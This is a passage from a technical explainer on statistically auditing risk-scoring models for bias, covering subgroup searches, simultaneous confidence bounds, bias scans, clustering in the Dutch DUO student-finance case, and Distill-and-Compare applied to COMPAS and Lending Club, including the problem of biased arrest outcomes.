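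Tramèr and colleagues also tested FairTest on biases they had planted. They started with a model that made random decisions about roughly a million invented people, then made the decisions depend on income in ten subgroups. FairTest reliably found strong biases in subgroups of a few hundred people. In larger subgroups, it found effects as small as 2.5% (apparently a 5-point gap between income groups, since the researchers measured each group's shift separately). It often missed small effects in small subgroups, but never reported a bias they had not planted.

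FairTest is meant for honest developers who want to find problems in their own systems. A dishonest developer could choose misleading explanatory attributes. For example, a retailer could declare distance from a rival's store an acceptable reason for a higher price. FairTest would then compare only customers who live at similar distances, and most of the price gap between richer and poorer customers could disappear from the report. An outside auditor should therefore decide which explanations are acceptable before running the search.

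### Why a search can miss a biased subgroup

FairTest's tree can miss a bias that appears only when several attributes combine. Suppose a model approves applicants who have an odd number of three characteristics: being Black, being female and being over 40. If all eight combinations are equally common, approval rates don't differ by race overall, or within any one of the groups of men, women, younger people or older people. No first split would therefore reveal racial bias, except through chance variation, so the tree can stop before it reaches women over 40, among whom the model approves every Black applicant and rejects every White one.

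A different search might find this pattern, but Kearns and colleagues proved that no fast method is likely to work on every data set. They showed that auditing a rich class of subgroups is as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, which here means using a rule from the same class to predict the model's decisions from protected attributes better than chance.

The table of approvals at the start of this section shows why the two problems are connected. The rule "the model refuses Black women and approves everyone else" correctly predicts 75% of the decisions, compared with 50% for guessing. More generally, when a model approves half of all applicants, any subgroup with an unusual selection rate provides a rule that beats guessing, and any rule that beats guessing identifies such a subgroup.

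Weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple descriptions that join attributes with "and", such as "Black and female and over 40". Under standard assumptions about computation, any method that always succeeds will take impractically long on some data sets as the number of attributes grows. A computer can check all 59,048 subgroups defined by ten yes-or-no attributes, but forty attributes define about 12 billion billion subgroups, which is too many to check individually.

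This is a worst-case result, but ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. An auditor can train a classifier to predict the model's decisions from protected attributes and test it on new records. If it beats chance there, some subgroup has an unusual selection rate. If it does not, either no subgroup in the class has a large disparity or the classifier failed to find one, and the auditor cannot tell which.

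The shortage is of computing time more than of data. The number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, not the number of subgroups. However, this depends on how Kearns and colleagues define unfairness. A model passes if every subgroup satisfies:

(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

Here γ is the tolerance. If a model approves 50% of applicants overall but refuses everyone in a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, the product is 0.005. A 1-point difference in approval rate for a subgroup that makes up half the population gives the same product. With a tolerance of 0.01, the model would pass in both cases, so this definition can allow very harsh treatment of a small group.

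### Flagging and certifying groups

An auditor who already has a list of groups still needs to know which of the measured disparities are real. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate margins of error that hold for all the groups at once. They use a version of the bootstrap:

1. Calculate each group's disparity, such as its error rate minus the overall error rate.
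2. Draw the same number of records at random from the original data, with replacement, and recalculate every disparity.
3. Find how far each disparity moved from its original value, adjust for group size, and keep only the largest movement among all the groups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that only 5% of the largest movements exceed.

The auditor uses this value to set the margin for every group. Because it comes from the group whose estimate moved most in each resample, all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability when the data set is large. The method also accounts for overlap between groups. The estimates for women and for women under 25, for example, tend to move together, so the margins can be narrower than with a Bonferroni correction.

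Small groups still have wide margins. In the recommended version, the auditor chooses a minimum share of the records, such as 1%. For groups above that share, the margin widens as in an ordinary confidence interval, so a group a quarter of the size has a margin twice as wide. For groups below it, halving the size quadruples the margin. The bounds are also less reliable on small data sets. In simulations where all the bounds should have held at once 90% of the time, they did so 82% to 84% of the time with 100 records and 88% to 91% with 1,600.

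Cherian and Candès give different guarantees for two kinds of conclusion about a group. *Certifying* a group means concluding that its disparity is within a chosen tolerance. If the auditor sets the error rate at 10%, the probability of issuing even one false certificate is at most 10%. This extends the equivalence test from a single comparison to a list of groups. *Flagging* a group means concluding that its disparity exceeds the tolerance. For flags, the auditor uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, so on average at most 10% of them are false.

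Certificates must meet a stricter standard than flags because a false certificate can hide a real problem, while a false flag may lead only to an unnecessary investigation. A group that receives neither may still have a problem.

The researchers applied the method to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, using groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk, was more than 5 percentage points above average. ProPublica had found a high rate among Black defendants, and the researchers traced this disparity to the younger ones. They also flagged nearly every other group of people under 25, which suggests that the problem affects young defendants more generally.

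When Cherian and Candès also examined how often defendants with a high-risk label went on to reoffend, they flagged different groups: women, women under 25 and White women under 25. They flagged these groups because a high-risk label was correct at least 5 points less often for them than on average. Since each group contains the next, the three flags may reflect a single disparity among young White women. An auditor can't work out the number of separate problems from the limit on false flags.

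### Scanning for wrong predictions

The bias scan of Zhang and Neill doesn't need a list of groups. It looks for a subgroup whose real outcomes differ most convincingly from a model's predicted probabilities. For each subgroup, the auditor finds the factor *q* by which the predicted odds would have to be multiplied to fit the outcomes best, then calculates how much the fit improves:

score = log(*q*) × Σ*y*ᵢ − Σ log(1 − *p*ᵢ + *q* × *p*ᵢ)

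Here *p*ᵢ is a person's predicted probability of reoffending, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for each of 200 people and 100 of them reoffend. The best *q* is 1.5, and the score is about 4.1. The same error in a larger subgroup would give a higher score.

The scan adjusts one attribute at a time, finding the best set of values for it while the others stay fixed, and stops when the score no longer rises. This is fast but does not always find the highest score. To check whether a score could be due to chance, the auditor simulates outcomes as if the model's predictions were correct and repeats the search on each simulated data set. The highest score from the real data has to exceed the highest score from nearly every simulation. Repeating the whole search accounts for the number of subgroups considered.

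Zhang and Neill applied the scan to COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants, after converting the scores into probabilities of reoffending. The predictions were too low for defendants with more than five prior offences (60% predicted, 72% observed) and too high for those with none (38% predicted, 29% observed). They then adjusted the predictions for prior offences and ran the scan again. The new predictions were too low for men under 25 (50% predicted, 60% observed) and too high for some women charged with misdemeanours (38% predicted, 21% observed). They found no significant bias of this kind by race.

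The result for young men is compatible with Cherian and Candès's finding that COMPAS wrongly labels too many young people high-risk, though the two seem to conflict. If a group reoffends more often, a model may give more of its members high scores, including members who do not reoffend, while still underestimating the group's average risk.

Kearns and colleagues object that scanning all possible subgroups risks false alarms and overfitting. The simulations address the false alarms but not the overfitting. For example, the group of women included only the 202 whose COMPAS scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, and this odd list is probably partly due to chance. When Zhang and Neill repeated their analysis of several data sets with half the records held out, the biases in the held-out half had the same direction but were smaller. An auditor should therefore estimate the size of a bias from records that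 the scan did not use.

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) adapts the scan to look for subgroups within a protected class, such as young women among all women. The auditor can choose to look for differences in error rates or in how well predictions match outcomes.

### Clustering people without protected attributes

An auditor may have no data on ethnicity, partly because European privacy law restricts its collection. The EU's AI Act allows some use of such data where detecting bias strictly requires it, but how this fits with privacy law remains uncertain. The auditor can instead group people by their other features, find the groups that the model treats worst, and investigate who is in them.

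In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) worked with the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit to test this approach on a real case. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, used a risk score to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The score depended mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. A student aged 15 to 18 in basic vocational education who lived within a kilometre of their parents normally scored 120, while a university student over 25 who lived more than 50 kilometres away scored 4. DUO treated scores of 60 or more as high-risk. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

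The clustering method starts with all students in one cluster. At each step it takes the cluster in which high-risk classifications vary most and divides it into two sets of students with similar features. It keeps the division if both sets are large enough, and continues until no further division is possible. Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters with 80% of the data. They then used the remaining 20% to test whether each cluster's high-risk rate differed from that of everyone else, with a Bonferroni correction. In their simulations, clusters seemed to differ even when there was no bias if no data was held out, and the rate of false alarms was well above 5% without the correction.

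For 214,599 students in 2014, the method produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | Classified as high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Cluster 1 contained only university students. Students in cluster 3 were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The researchers had no data on individual students' backgrounds, so they estimated the non-European shares in the last column afterwards from national statistics for each combination of education, age and distance. In data from 2019, the method produced two clusters. One had a high-risk rate of 17% and an estimated non-European share of 14%, and the other had a high-risk rate of 46% and an estimated non-European share of 36%.

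The clusters therefore pointed towards the students who had suffered discrimination. But the significance tests add little evidence of bias here. DUO's rule assigned scores using the same three features that defined the clusters, so the clusters were almost certain to have different high-risk rates. The national statistics provided the link to migration background. Holstege and colleagues accept that clustering alone cannot establish discrimination and present it as a starting point for human experts.

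The risk scores were also only part of the process, because DUO staff used them to decide whom to investigate. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), figures from Statistics Netherlands showed that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others even when the risk of fraud was low. An audit of the scores alone could not have found this disparity.

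### Subgroups that are unrecorded or too small

A search can find a subgroup only if the recorded features describe it, at least approximately. In the pymetrics study, a search by race would have left out the many applicants whose race was not recorded. A proxy can stand in for a missing attribute, but it weakens the signal. Even in DUO's cluster 3, most students did not have a non-European migration background. If a model raised the high-risk rate by 20 points for students with that background, and no other factor affected the rate, the rate in cluster 3 would be only about 5 points higher than in the other two clusters combined.

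The subgroup also needs enough members. Suppose an auditor has 100,000 records with ten evenly split yes-or-no attributes, and the model approves half of all applicants. A subgroup defined by all ten attributes has about 98 members. If the auditor chose this subgroup in advance, the detection floor would be a gap of about 14 points between its selection rate and everyone else's. If the auditor instead searched all 59,048 subgroups with a Bonferroni correction, the floor would be about 29 points. With a million records, the floor for that search would still be about 9 points.

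## Training a readable copy and comparing it with real outcomes

A subgroup search finds people a model treats differently, but it doesn't measure how much each feature raises or lowers their scores. An auditor who has both the scores and the real outcomes can estimate this with Distill-and-Compare, a method Tan and colleagues published in 2018. The auditor trains one readable model to reproduce the scores and another to predict the outcomes, then compares each feature's effect in the two models. For example, if being female raises the risk score more than the real risk, the scoring model may be biased against women. The auditor doesn't need to decide in advance which feature to suspect.

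### The two models

For each person, the audit data contain a set of features, a risk score *S* and an outcome *O*, which is 1 if the predicted event happened (such as a new arrest or an unpaid loan) and 0 if it did not. The auditor trains the student model by minimising the average squared difference between the actual score and the student's prediction *Ŝ*:

(1/*T*) Σ (*S*ₜ − *Ŝ*ₜ)²

Here *T* is the number of people. Because the errors are squared, one error of 4 points counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 point.

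The outcome model estimates the probability *p* of the event for each person. The auditor trains it by minimising a different penalty, the log loss:

−(1/*T*) Σ [*O*ₜ log *p*ₜ + (1 − *O*ₜ) log(1 − *p*ₜ)]

The penalty is small if the model gave the actual outcome a high probability, and very large if it gave that outcome a probability close to zero.

Both models are trained on the same people and features and have the same mathematical form. Otherwise, a difference between them might come from the auditor's choices instead of the scoring model. Tan and colleagues also include protected attributes, even if the scoring model never received them. If the scoring model depends on race through proxies that are missing from the audit data, their effect will appear in the student as a contribution from race.

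Tan and colleagues suggest that if race contributes nothing to the student's predictions, this is a sign that the scoring model has no racial bias. This test can miss bias when the audit data include a proxy for race, because the student can then assign the whole effect to the proxy. Similarly, a student trained to predict Staples' online prices from distance and income would show a contribution from distance and none from income, even though poorer customers paid more.

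### Why the models are additive

Tan and colleagues use a *generalized additive model*, which calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds the contributions up. Their version also has terms for pairs of features:

*g*(*y*) = *h*₀ + Σ *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *h*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *h*₀ is the baseline, *h*ᵢ is the contribution of feature *i*, and *h*ᵢⱼ is an adjustment for a particular combination of features *i* and *j*. In the outcome model, the total *g*(*y*) is the log-odds of the event, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose the baseline is −0.2, being 22 adds 0.6, and three prior offences add 0.5. The total is 0.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 71%.

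The auditor can plot each contribution as a curve, which doesn't have to be a straight line. For example, the effect of age might fall steeply between 20 and 30 and then level off. Tan and colleagues build the curves from many small decision trees, each of which uses only one feature or one pair of features. With the more flexible models, they found a difference between scores and outcomes among the youngest defendants. They found no difference on age when they used logistic regression, which allows only a single slope for that feature.

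The two models can be compared because both are additive. Leaving aside the pairwise terms, being 22 contributes one number to the student and one to the outcome model, whatever the person's other features, so the auditor can subtract one from the other. Two decision trees can't be compared term by term, since one might divide people first by age and the other by prior offences. Trees can also change a lot after a small change in the data. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2017) rejected trees for this reason in *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, an earlier version of the work, because they were likely to suggest biases that do not exist.

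### Putting scores and outcomes on the same scale

A score from 1 to 10 and log-odds have different units, so the auditor has to relate them before subtracting. The auditor groups people by score, calculates how often the event happened in each group, and plots the log-odds of the event against the score. If the plot is close to a straight line, as it was for COMPAS, the auditor can train the student model on the raw scores.

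For a score that the Chicago police used, the line was nearly flat up to about 350 and then rose sharply. Tan and colleagues suggest that the score may have fitted its original training data well but not the people in the audit data, or that its developers may have compressed the less important part of the scale. In such cases, the auditor fits a rising curve that converts the scores into log-odds, then trains the student on the converted values.

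Calibration also hides some real flaws. If a model overstated everyone's risk by the same amount, calibration would correct the error before the comparison began. Distill-and-Compare can therefore reveal that a model overstates risk for one group relative to another, but not that it overstates risk in general.

The 2017 version put the two models on a common scale by dividing each feature's contributions by their standard deviation. For a feature with only two values, such as sex in COMPAS records, this removes the size of the effect and leaves only its direction. A score that raised women's risk by ten times as much as the outcomes justified would therefore seem to match the outcomes perfectly. The published version compares the models in log-odds instead, which preserves the size of the effect.

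### The interval for a difference

Some difference between the two models will arise by chance, so the auditor calculates a 95% confidence interval for it:

difference ± 1.96 × √[Var(student) + Var(outcome) − 2 Cov(student, outcome)]

The variances measure how much each contribution would change with a different sample of people. The covariance measures how much the two contributions would change together, which they usually do because both models learn from the same people.

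Suppose belonging to group B contributes 0.30 more to the student than to the outcome model. If the variances are 0.01 and 0.02 and the covariance is 0.005, the expression under the square root is 0.01 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.02. Its square root is about 0.141, and the interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.58. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. The scores put the odds for members of group B about 35% higher than the outcomes suggest, but the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 78%.

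An auditor who ignored the covariance would get an interval from −0.04 to 0.64 and report no significant difference. Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is even less sensitive. In this example they overlap widely, since they extend 0.20 and 0.28 on either side of their estimates. Tan and colleagues often describe their results in terms of overlap, but overlap is weak evidence that two models match.

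To estimate the variances, they set aside 15% of the data for testing and divide the rest into training and validation sets several times. They train both models on each division and average the results, then repeat the process with other test sets and measure how much the averages vary. They describe the resulting intervals as conservative, meaning somewhat too wide.

Each interval covers a single value of a feature, such as age 50, so reading a whole curve amounts to running many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The auditor can widen the intervals to cover the whole curve at once, but Tan and colleagues did not do this.

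### Tests on scores with known inputs

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose inputs they knew. One score estimates whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. They calculated the score for 126,457 stops from 2012 and trained a student on 40 features. The student recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. This was an easy test because the score was additive and the data contained all its inputs.

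The Chicago police score estimated a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police released 16 features and said that the score used eight of them. A student model trained on all 16 gave weight to those eight and almost none to the other eight, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused features, so the student model could have used them as substitutes for the real inputs. However, the only evidence of which features the score used was the police department's statement.

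The outcome model can also mislead, as it did with the Chicago data. It used eight features that the police score left out, and including them changed the contributions of the eight features that both used. A difference on one of those shared features might therefore come from the extra inputs rather than a flaw in the score. The 2017 version recommends training the outcome model twice, once with all the features and once with only those the black-box model uses, if the auditor knows which they are.

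In 2017, Tan and colleagues also tested the method on a bias they had added themselves. They randomly split the people in the COMPAS data into two halves, then added 1 point to the scores in one half and subtracted 1 point from the scores in the other. The method detected the 2-point difference, but that is a large gap on a ten-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, so the test is little evidence of whether the method can detect small biases.

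### COMPAS and ProPublica's data

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a set of risk scores from the company Northpointe, now called Equivant. The company calculates them from the answers to 137 questions, which come from defendants or their criminal records. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe told ProPublica in 2016 that its formula included education and employment, but the company kept the calculations secret.

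According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, officials in Broward County, Florida, mainly used the scores to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The county sheriff's office supplied scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people, 11,757 of whom were scored at the pretrial stage. ProPublica matched these people to public criminal records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75%. For most of the analysis, reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets and some minor violations.

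ProPublica treated medium and high scores as "higher risk" and compared them with what happened:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low-risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe defended the score with measures like the one in the last row, which is nearly equal for the two groups. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot equalise both kinds of measure. ProPublica also adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and later reoffending, and reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than White defendants to get a higher-risk label. Other researchers dispute this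 result.

The data set contains an error that went unnoticed for three years. ProPublica left out people it had observed for less than two years, but only if they had not reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the data set therefore included 998 too many reoffenders, and that the two-year reoffending rate should have been 36.2% instead of 45.1%. Correcting the error does not change the proportion of non-reoffenders who were labeled higher-risk.

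Tan and colleagues used a version of these data with 6,172 people, 46% of whom had reoffended, so their outcome model was trained on the inflated rate. The effect is probably limited, because including too many people with one outcome mainly changes the baseline of a log-odds model, not the contributions of the features. Some distortion is still possible because the extra people had all reoffended quickly and may differ from those who took longer.

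### How the COMPAS scores differed from the outcomes

The student and the outcome model each used six features: age, race, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and length of stay in jail. The two models' curves for prior offences were similar over most of the range. Tan and colleagues took this as a sign that the student was a good copy, which made them more confident about the differences they found elsewhere.

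Being Black raised the COMPAS score and being White lowered it, both by more than the outcomes justified. The 2017 version also reported that COMPAS rated Native Americans as high-risk although their outcomes suggested a relatively low risk. But the data include only 11 Native Americans, so this result deserves little weight.

For most ages between 20 and 70, the two models were close. At 18 and 19, the student predicted low risk, while the outcome model showed the highest risk of any age. An auditor looking only for racial bias would have missed this apparent leniency towards teenagers, which fits with Zhang and Neill's finding that COMPAS underestimated the risk for men under 25. The evidence is unclear for people over 70, who made up only about 0.5% of the sample, or some 30 people. The 2017 version found too little data to conclude that the models differed for this group, whereas the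 published version reports that they did.

The student also overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for men, relative to the outcomes. ProPublica's figures are consistent with this, since 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it. The pairwise term for sex and prior offences was similar in both models, raising the predicted risk for women with more than 10 to 20 prior offences and lowering it for women with few.

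In 2017, Tan and colleagues called these differences biases. In the published version, they wrote more cautiously that COMPAS "disagrees with ground-truth outcomes" and listed other possible explanations. Only 3% of the sample were aged 18 to 20 and only 19% were women, so COMPAS's developers or the auditors may have had too little data on these groups. The developers may also have kept the formula simple for extreme ages, where outcomes are hard to predict.

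Another possible explanation is that COMPAS handles combinations of features poorly. When Tan and colleagues added pairwise terms, they found that being very young interacted strongly with sex, the seriousness of the charge, and length of stay. If the COMPAS formula has no such terms, it may compensate by lowering the score for all teenagers. The score may also depend on information that ProPublica never obtained. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations, but an auditor can use it to decide where to investigate.

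### Lending Club

Tan and colleagues also applied the method to Lending Club, an online company that arranged loans between individuals and graded each loan for risk. They used about 42,500 loans issued from 2007 to 2011, 15% of which defaulted.

On the Lending Club loans, the student and the outcome model differed most clearly in a pairwise term for mortgage status and loan year. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the predicted risk of default more for borrowers who took out their loans in 2007 or 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than for later borrowers. The student showed the same pattern much more weakly. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated its model slowly as the economy changed. A simpler explanation is that the outcome model was trained on defaults that happened after Lending Club had graded the loans, so it could reflect a crisis that was not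 yet in the company's data.

### How closely the students copied the scores

The comparison is reliable only if both models are accurate. Tan and colleagues measured the student's fidelity by its *root mean squared error*, the square root of its average squared error. They measured the outcome model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. As a benchmark, they also trained random forests, which are more flexible but hard to read.

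| Score and its range | Student's error | Random forest's error | Outcome model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Lending Club (2–36) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| Chicago police (0–500) | 16.5 | 14.0 | 0.95 |
| Stop-and-frisk (0–5) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.85 |

An error of 2 points on COMPAS is large. Predicting the average score for everyone would give an error of about 2.8, so the student explains only about half of the variation in the scores. By the same calculation, the Lending Club student in the 2017 version explains about 97%. The random forest copied COMPAS no better, so the student's simple form is probably not the cause. Tan and colleagues think the main problem is missing inputs, and a separate statistical test supports this.

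The findings about COMPAS are therefore much less secure than those about the other scores. The student model shows how the COMPAS scores vary with six features, but it does not reconstruct the formula.

### When the outcomes are biased too

Distill-and-Compare treats the recorded outcomes as the standard for judging the scores. Tan and colleagues warn that these outcomes may reflect discrimination against African Americans. Whether someone is arrested again depends on police decisions as well as the person's behavior.

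Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in group A and only 50% of those in group B. The recorded reoffending rates will be 30% and 20%. A score that predicts arrests accurately will rate group A as riskier, and so will the outcome model. The auditor will find no difference between the score and the model, and so no bias. If another score correctly gave both groups the same risk, the comparison would make it look biased in favour of group A.

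The direction of the error depends on the offence. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a source reporting that Black Americans are more than twice as likely as White Americans to be arrested for drug offences, although surveys suggest that White Americans are at least as likely to use or sell drugs. If arrests generally overstate reoffending by Black defendants, COMPAS overstates their risk by more than Tan and colleagues' comparison suggests.

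Some researchers prefer to use only arrests for violent crimes, where the police have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Within states, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at a higher rate, mostly because police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders had lower arrest rates. Arrests for violent crimes are therefore not a neutral standard either, and no single adjustment would correct the outcomes for every type of crime.

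Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova show how an auditor can test whether a conclusion survives such errors. They assume that arrests capture all reoffending by Black defendants but miss some reoffending by White defendants, then calculate how the results would change. (They chose this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and their method also works without it.)

In ProPublica's data, 349 White defendants had a higher-risk label and no new arrest. If 33 of them had reoffended without being caught, the label would have been as accurate for White defendants as for Black ones. If more than 33 had, it would have been more accurate for White defendants, reversing the small difference in ProPublica's table. Uncaught reoffending cannot easily explain the gap in error rates. Even if enough White defendants had escaped arrest to make the true reoffending rates equal, the share of White non-reoffenders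 with a higher-risk label would, by the formulas, be between 5% and 29%, still well below the 45% for Black non-reoffenders.

Other researchers have tried to measure bias in the arrests. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compares otherwise similar Black and White people in the COMPAS data and estimates the gap in recorded reoffending at 12.4% to 19.0%, depending on the method. The study calls this a strong indication of bias in arrests but not conclusive proof, since the two groups may differ in ways the data do not capture. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys to estimate what share of offences lead to an arrest, then divides the number of arrests by that share. If one in five offences leads to an arrest, for example, 100 arrests imply 500 offences. An auditor could use such estimates as a better standard,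 but they would be only as accurate as the surveys, and they give totals for groups instead of outcomes for individuals.

Scores can also change the outcomes that auditors later use to judge them. A defendant detained because of a high score has less opportunity to reoffend. ProPublica tried to exclude time in custody, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's datasets, notes that the records do not clearly show who was released before trial. In lending, a bad grade can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. If a lender has overcharged one group, that group's defaults will partly reflect the overcharging, and an outcome model will count them as evidence of risk.

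### What later work made of the method

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) thought Tan and colleagues had probably chosen the right form of model for COMPAS, but considered the analysis invalid because so many of the inputs were missing. If age is correlated with answers that ProPublica did not have, part of the effect of those answers will appear as an effect of age in the student model. Rudin and colleagues' own reconstruction, which relied on different assumptions, suggests that the contribution of age falls steadily from the youngest defendants onwards. This casts doubt on the idea that COMPAS itself gives teenagers lower scores because of their age, although 18- and 19-year-olds may still receive lower scores for other reasons.

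Two of the method's creators, Tan and Caruana, later helped show that the choice of algorithm matters even among additive models. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan and colleagues trained several kinds of additive model on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. Six had almost identical AUCs, between 0.742 and 0.745, but one of these showed a strong effect of race and another showed practically none.

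The difference came from how the algorithms choose features. The model with practically no racial effect was trained by repeatedly picking whichever feature reduced the error most, so features that overlap heavily with race, such as prior offences, can absorb its effect. A closely related algorithm takes each feature in turn, including race, and its model showed a much larger racial effect. That model also made better predictions for Asian defendants, for whom the first model's loss was about 6% higher, but there were only 31 of them.

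If an auditor uses Distill-and-Compare with an algorithm that concentrates effects on a few features, the student and the outcome model could both omit race, and the difference in its estimated effect would then be close to zero. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models that spread the effect over many features, the same family Tan and colleagues used. An auditor can also train both models with several algorithms and check whether the difference persists.

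In 2021, Bao and colleagues advised researchers not to use the COMPAS data to demonstrate new fairness methods, because results without the legal and social context could mislead the public debate. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises their objections, which include bias in the recorded outcomes, errors in defendants' recorded race and the lack of a reliable record of who actually reoffended. Researchers still use the data, for example in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025). Distill-and-Compare needs both a commercial risk score and the real outcomes, and few other public data sets contain both.

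## When the audit data lack information the model used

Tan and colleagues' student model explained only about half of the variation in COMPAS scores, probably because ProPublica's records lack most of the questionnaire answers used to calculate them. Missing inputs make a student model less accurate and also distort the effects it shows for the recorded features. Those features can take on the effects of the missing ones, so a score may seem to depend on race when it doesn't, or seem not to when it does.

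### How a missing answer becomes an effect of race

Suppose a company's risk score equals one answer on a questionnaire, 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are two racial groups of equal size. In group B, 60% of people answer yes, and in group A, 40% do. The auditor has everyone's score and race but not their answers. The student's squared error is lowest if it predicts the average score for each group, which is 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. Race therefore contributes a gap of 0.2 to the student, although the company never used it:

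gap = (effect of a yes on the score) × (difference in the share answering yes) = 1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2

The gap would disappear if the auditor obtained the answers and retrained the student with them included. When the data include other features, the gap depends on how the answers differ between members of the two groups who are alike on those features. For example, if an unrecorded answer adds 2 points to a COMPAS score, which runs from 1 to 10, and the shares of the two groups who gave that answer differ by 25 percentage points, the gap would be half a point.

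People who are alike on the recorded features do get different scores, on average, depending on their race, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the student model that the original model uses race. Whether the difference is objectionable depends on the missing answer. For example, the COMPAS questionnaire asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. The company could defend using such an answer if it predicted reoffending well, but if it raised the score without predicting reoffending, it would put one group at a disadvantage for no good reason.

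Comparing the student with an outcome model helps because both models lack the answer. If a yes raises the real risk as much as it raises the score, race will contribute equally to both models. Its contributions will differ if the score gives the answer too much or too little weight.

### Testing for missing inputs

Tan and colleagues propose a test for whether the audit data lack an important input. If a missing feature affects both the score and the real outcome, the student and the outcome model should tend to be wrong about the same people.

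Suppose half of all defendants answer yes to an unrecorded question. A yes adds 2 points to the score, and 50% of those who answer yes reoffend, compared with 30% of the others. The student predicts a score halfway between the two groups' scores, so it is 1 point too low for everyone who answered yes and 1 point too high for everyone else. The outcome model predicts a 40% risk for everyone, which is also too low for those who answered yes and too high for the rest. The correlation between the two models' errors is only about 0.2 because each person either reoffends or does not, so most of the outcome model's error is chance.

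For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the Lending Club, Chicago police and stop-and-frisk scores, the intervals all lay between 0 and 0.03. The COMPAS figure is small, but the example shows that even an important missing answer may not produce a large one. (The example uses signed errors. Tan and colleagues' notation suggests that they may have used only the size of each error, so the figures may not be directly comparable.)

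Errors can also be correlated because both models are too simple in the same way. This is unlikely for COMPAS, because random forests copied the scores no better. A shortage of training data does not explain the poor copy either. When Tan and colleagues added about 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes, the student's error fell only from 2.0 to 1.98 points. When they trained it on 1,000 people, the error rose only to 2.1.

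The test cannot detect a missing feature that affects the score but does not predict the outcome. In the example, if the reoffending rate were 40% for both answers, the correlation would be zero, even though answering yes would still add 2 points. Bias could plausibly arise this way, since a question about money or work could raise poorer people's scores without predicting arrests. The student model would still reproduce the scores poorly, so an auditor should treat low fidelity as a warning even when the test detects nothing.

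The test also misses an input that the recorded features predict almost perfectly. Leaving out that input causes almost no errors in either model, but both models attribute its effect to the wrong features. An auditor can check how sensitive the test is on a particular data set by deleting a known input and rerunning the test.

### Reading the effect of age from the lowest scores

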